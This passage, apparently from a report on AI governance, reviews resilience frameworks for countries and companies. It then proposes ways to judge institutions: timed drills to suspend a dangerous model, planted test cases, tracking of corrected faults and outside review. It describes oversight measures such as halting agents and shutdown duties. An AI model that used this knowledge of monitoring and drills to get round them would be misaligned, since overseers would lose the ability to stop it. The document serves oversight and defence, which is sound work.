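| | Meaning | Examples for a country (cyberattacks) | Examples for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Existing conditions that make a society easier to harm | Dependence on online services; share of businesses attacked | How widely its agents are used; how much they may do without approval |
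| Coping capacity | Means of absorbing a shock and recovering straight afterwards | Emergency response teams; number of security specialists; speed of installing fixes | Ways to halt an agent; records of what it did; repair of the harm |
| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures that make harm rarer or milder | Training of future specialists; secure design; security standards | Public incident reports; limits fixed in advance; testing by outsiders |

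Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia. They found some plausible weaknesses, including the lack of any requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA. But they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no comparable figures for other countries and no definition of "enough". They did not attempt an overall score.

The Australian figures also show that how prepared a country looks depends on the indicator chosen. An international cybersecurity index put Australia in its top group, as a model for others, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the government's own security requirements in 2024. The index and the audit measured different things, and a minister who saw only the index would have had little reason to worry. The framework relies heavily on the Global Health Security Index for biological threats, so its results there are subject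 to the unresolved dispute over whether that index predicts anything.

The company version has 16 indicators. Simons and colleagues applied it to Microsoft by searching 21 of the company's public documents for 306 keywords and keeping 142 relevant passages. Microsoft said the most about safety measures that also help to sell products, such as verifying an agent's identity or testing what it can do. It said less about fixed limits, duties to shut agents down, public reports of incidents and compensation for people its agents harm. This pattern may be common because other companies have similar incentives, but evidence from one company cannot establish that.

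This method measures what a company writes. A company could improve its profile by publishing a better policy and changing nothing else, and another company with good unpublished safeguards would look worse than it is. Simons and colleagues acknowledge both problems and present Microsoft as an illustration rather than grading it.

Nobody has validated either version against outcomes. For the company version, Simons and colleagues suggest checking whether companies that cover more indicators have fewer or less serious incidents. Until someone does this, the framework is a sensible list of questions, but nobody should use its answers to decide how dangerous a model a country can tolerate. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers might give cyber risks lower priority in a country that proves resilient to them, but the American and British scores of 2019 are a good reason not to do so yet.

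Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that evidence on how well resilience measures work for AI is still sparse. They also argue, as Simons and colleagues note, that the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that each organisation tends to spend too little on it. Organisations probably also spend too little on testing it, because whoever pays for a good trial gets only a small part of the benefit.

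Researchers can start filling this gap before a catastrophe happens. For example, they could compare countries' scores with how quickly each country's websites installed the PHP fixes of October 2026. Trials can also test single measures, as one did for phishing training at a Californian hospital system. If a country scores well but still takes months to install an urgent fix, nobody should trust its score, although small emergencies may be a poor guide to very large ones.

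### A procedure for judging an institution

Even without a validated index, an outsider can judge a particular institution by combining evidence from timed drills, planted test cases, a count of corrected faults, and outside review.

Drills should measure the whole response time. If an AI regulator aims to suspend a dangerous model within 24 hours, each drill should continue until the developer has stopped a test copy of the model. Suppose four unannounced drills take 9, 12, 14 and 31 hours. The average, 16.5 hours, meets the target, but the regulator should be judged on the slowest drill, because it took place on a holiday weekend and an attacker can choose a holiday weekend too. Some drills should also take place while the head of the agency is unreachable.

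Testers can check whether an institution notices trouble by planting realistic cases in its normal work without telling the people on duty. In 2015, according to leaked results, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got weapons or fake explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that an inventory of scanners and trained staff would not have revealed.

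An office that catches ten planted cases out of ten could still be missing about a quarter of real ones, because an office with that miss rate would have roughly a 5% chance of catching all ten. If it catches 59 out of 59, it is reasonable to believe that it misses fewer than 5% of similar cases. The earlier example involved 59 quiet years, but testers can plant 59 cases in a few months. They should plant harmless cases as well, because an office that raises the alarm about everything will never miss a real threat, but its false alarms can overwhelm its reviewers. Somebody senior also has to know which cases are fake, so that nobody cuts off a real hospital because of one.

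The next step is to count the faults the institution has corrected. Britain had completed only 8 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus after 44 months. Each fault needs a named owner and a deadline, and it should count as corrected only when a later drill shows that it has gone. Otherwise officials can close it by writing a new plan. Judges should look at the serious faults separately, because an agency can reach a good total by correcting the easy ones. They should not penalise an agency just for finding more faults than last year, since its drills may have become harder, but they should treat finding the same fault three times as much worse.

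Finally, outsiders should choose the scenarios, watch the drills and publish what they see. People who write a plan tend to test it against the emergency they planned for, as British officials did with influenza. The reviewers need the right to interview junior staff, and someone outside the institution should choose and pay them, as in the pollution audits in Gujarat. The report and the plan of action could follow the Inquiry's deadlines of three and six months. Reviewers can withhold details that would help an attacker and still publish response times, the share of planted cases caught and the number of serious faults not yet fixed.

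An AI institution has to repeat all this more often than every three years, because a drill based on last year's models may reveal little about how it would cope with this year's. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), a risk now becomes a priority for Britain's national exercise programme when its estimated impact increases substantially. An AI regulator could similarly run a new drill, with new planted cases, whenever evaluators find that a model has a dangerous ability that earlier ones lacked.
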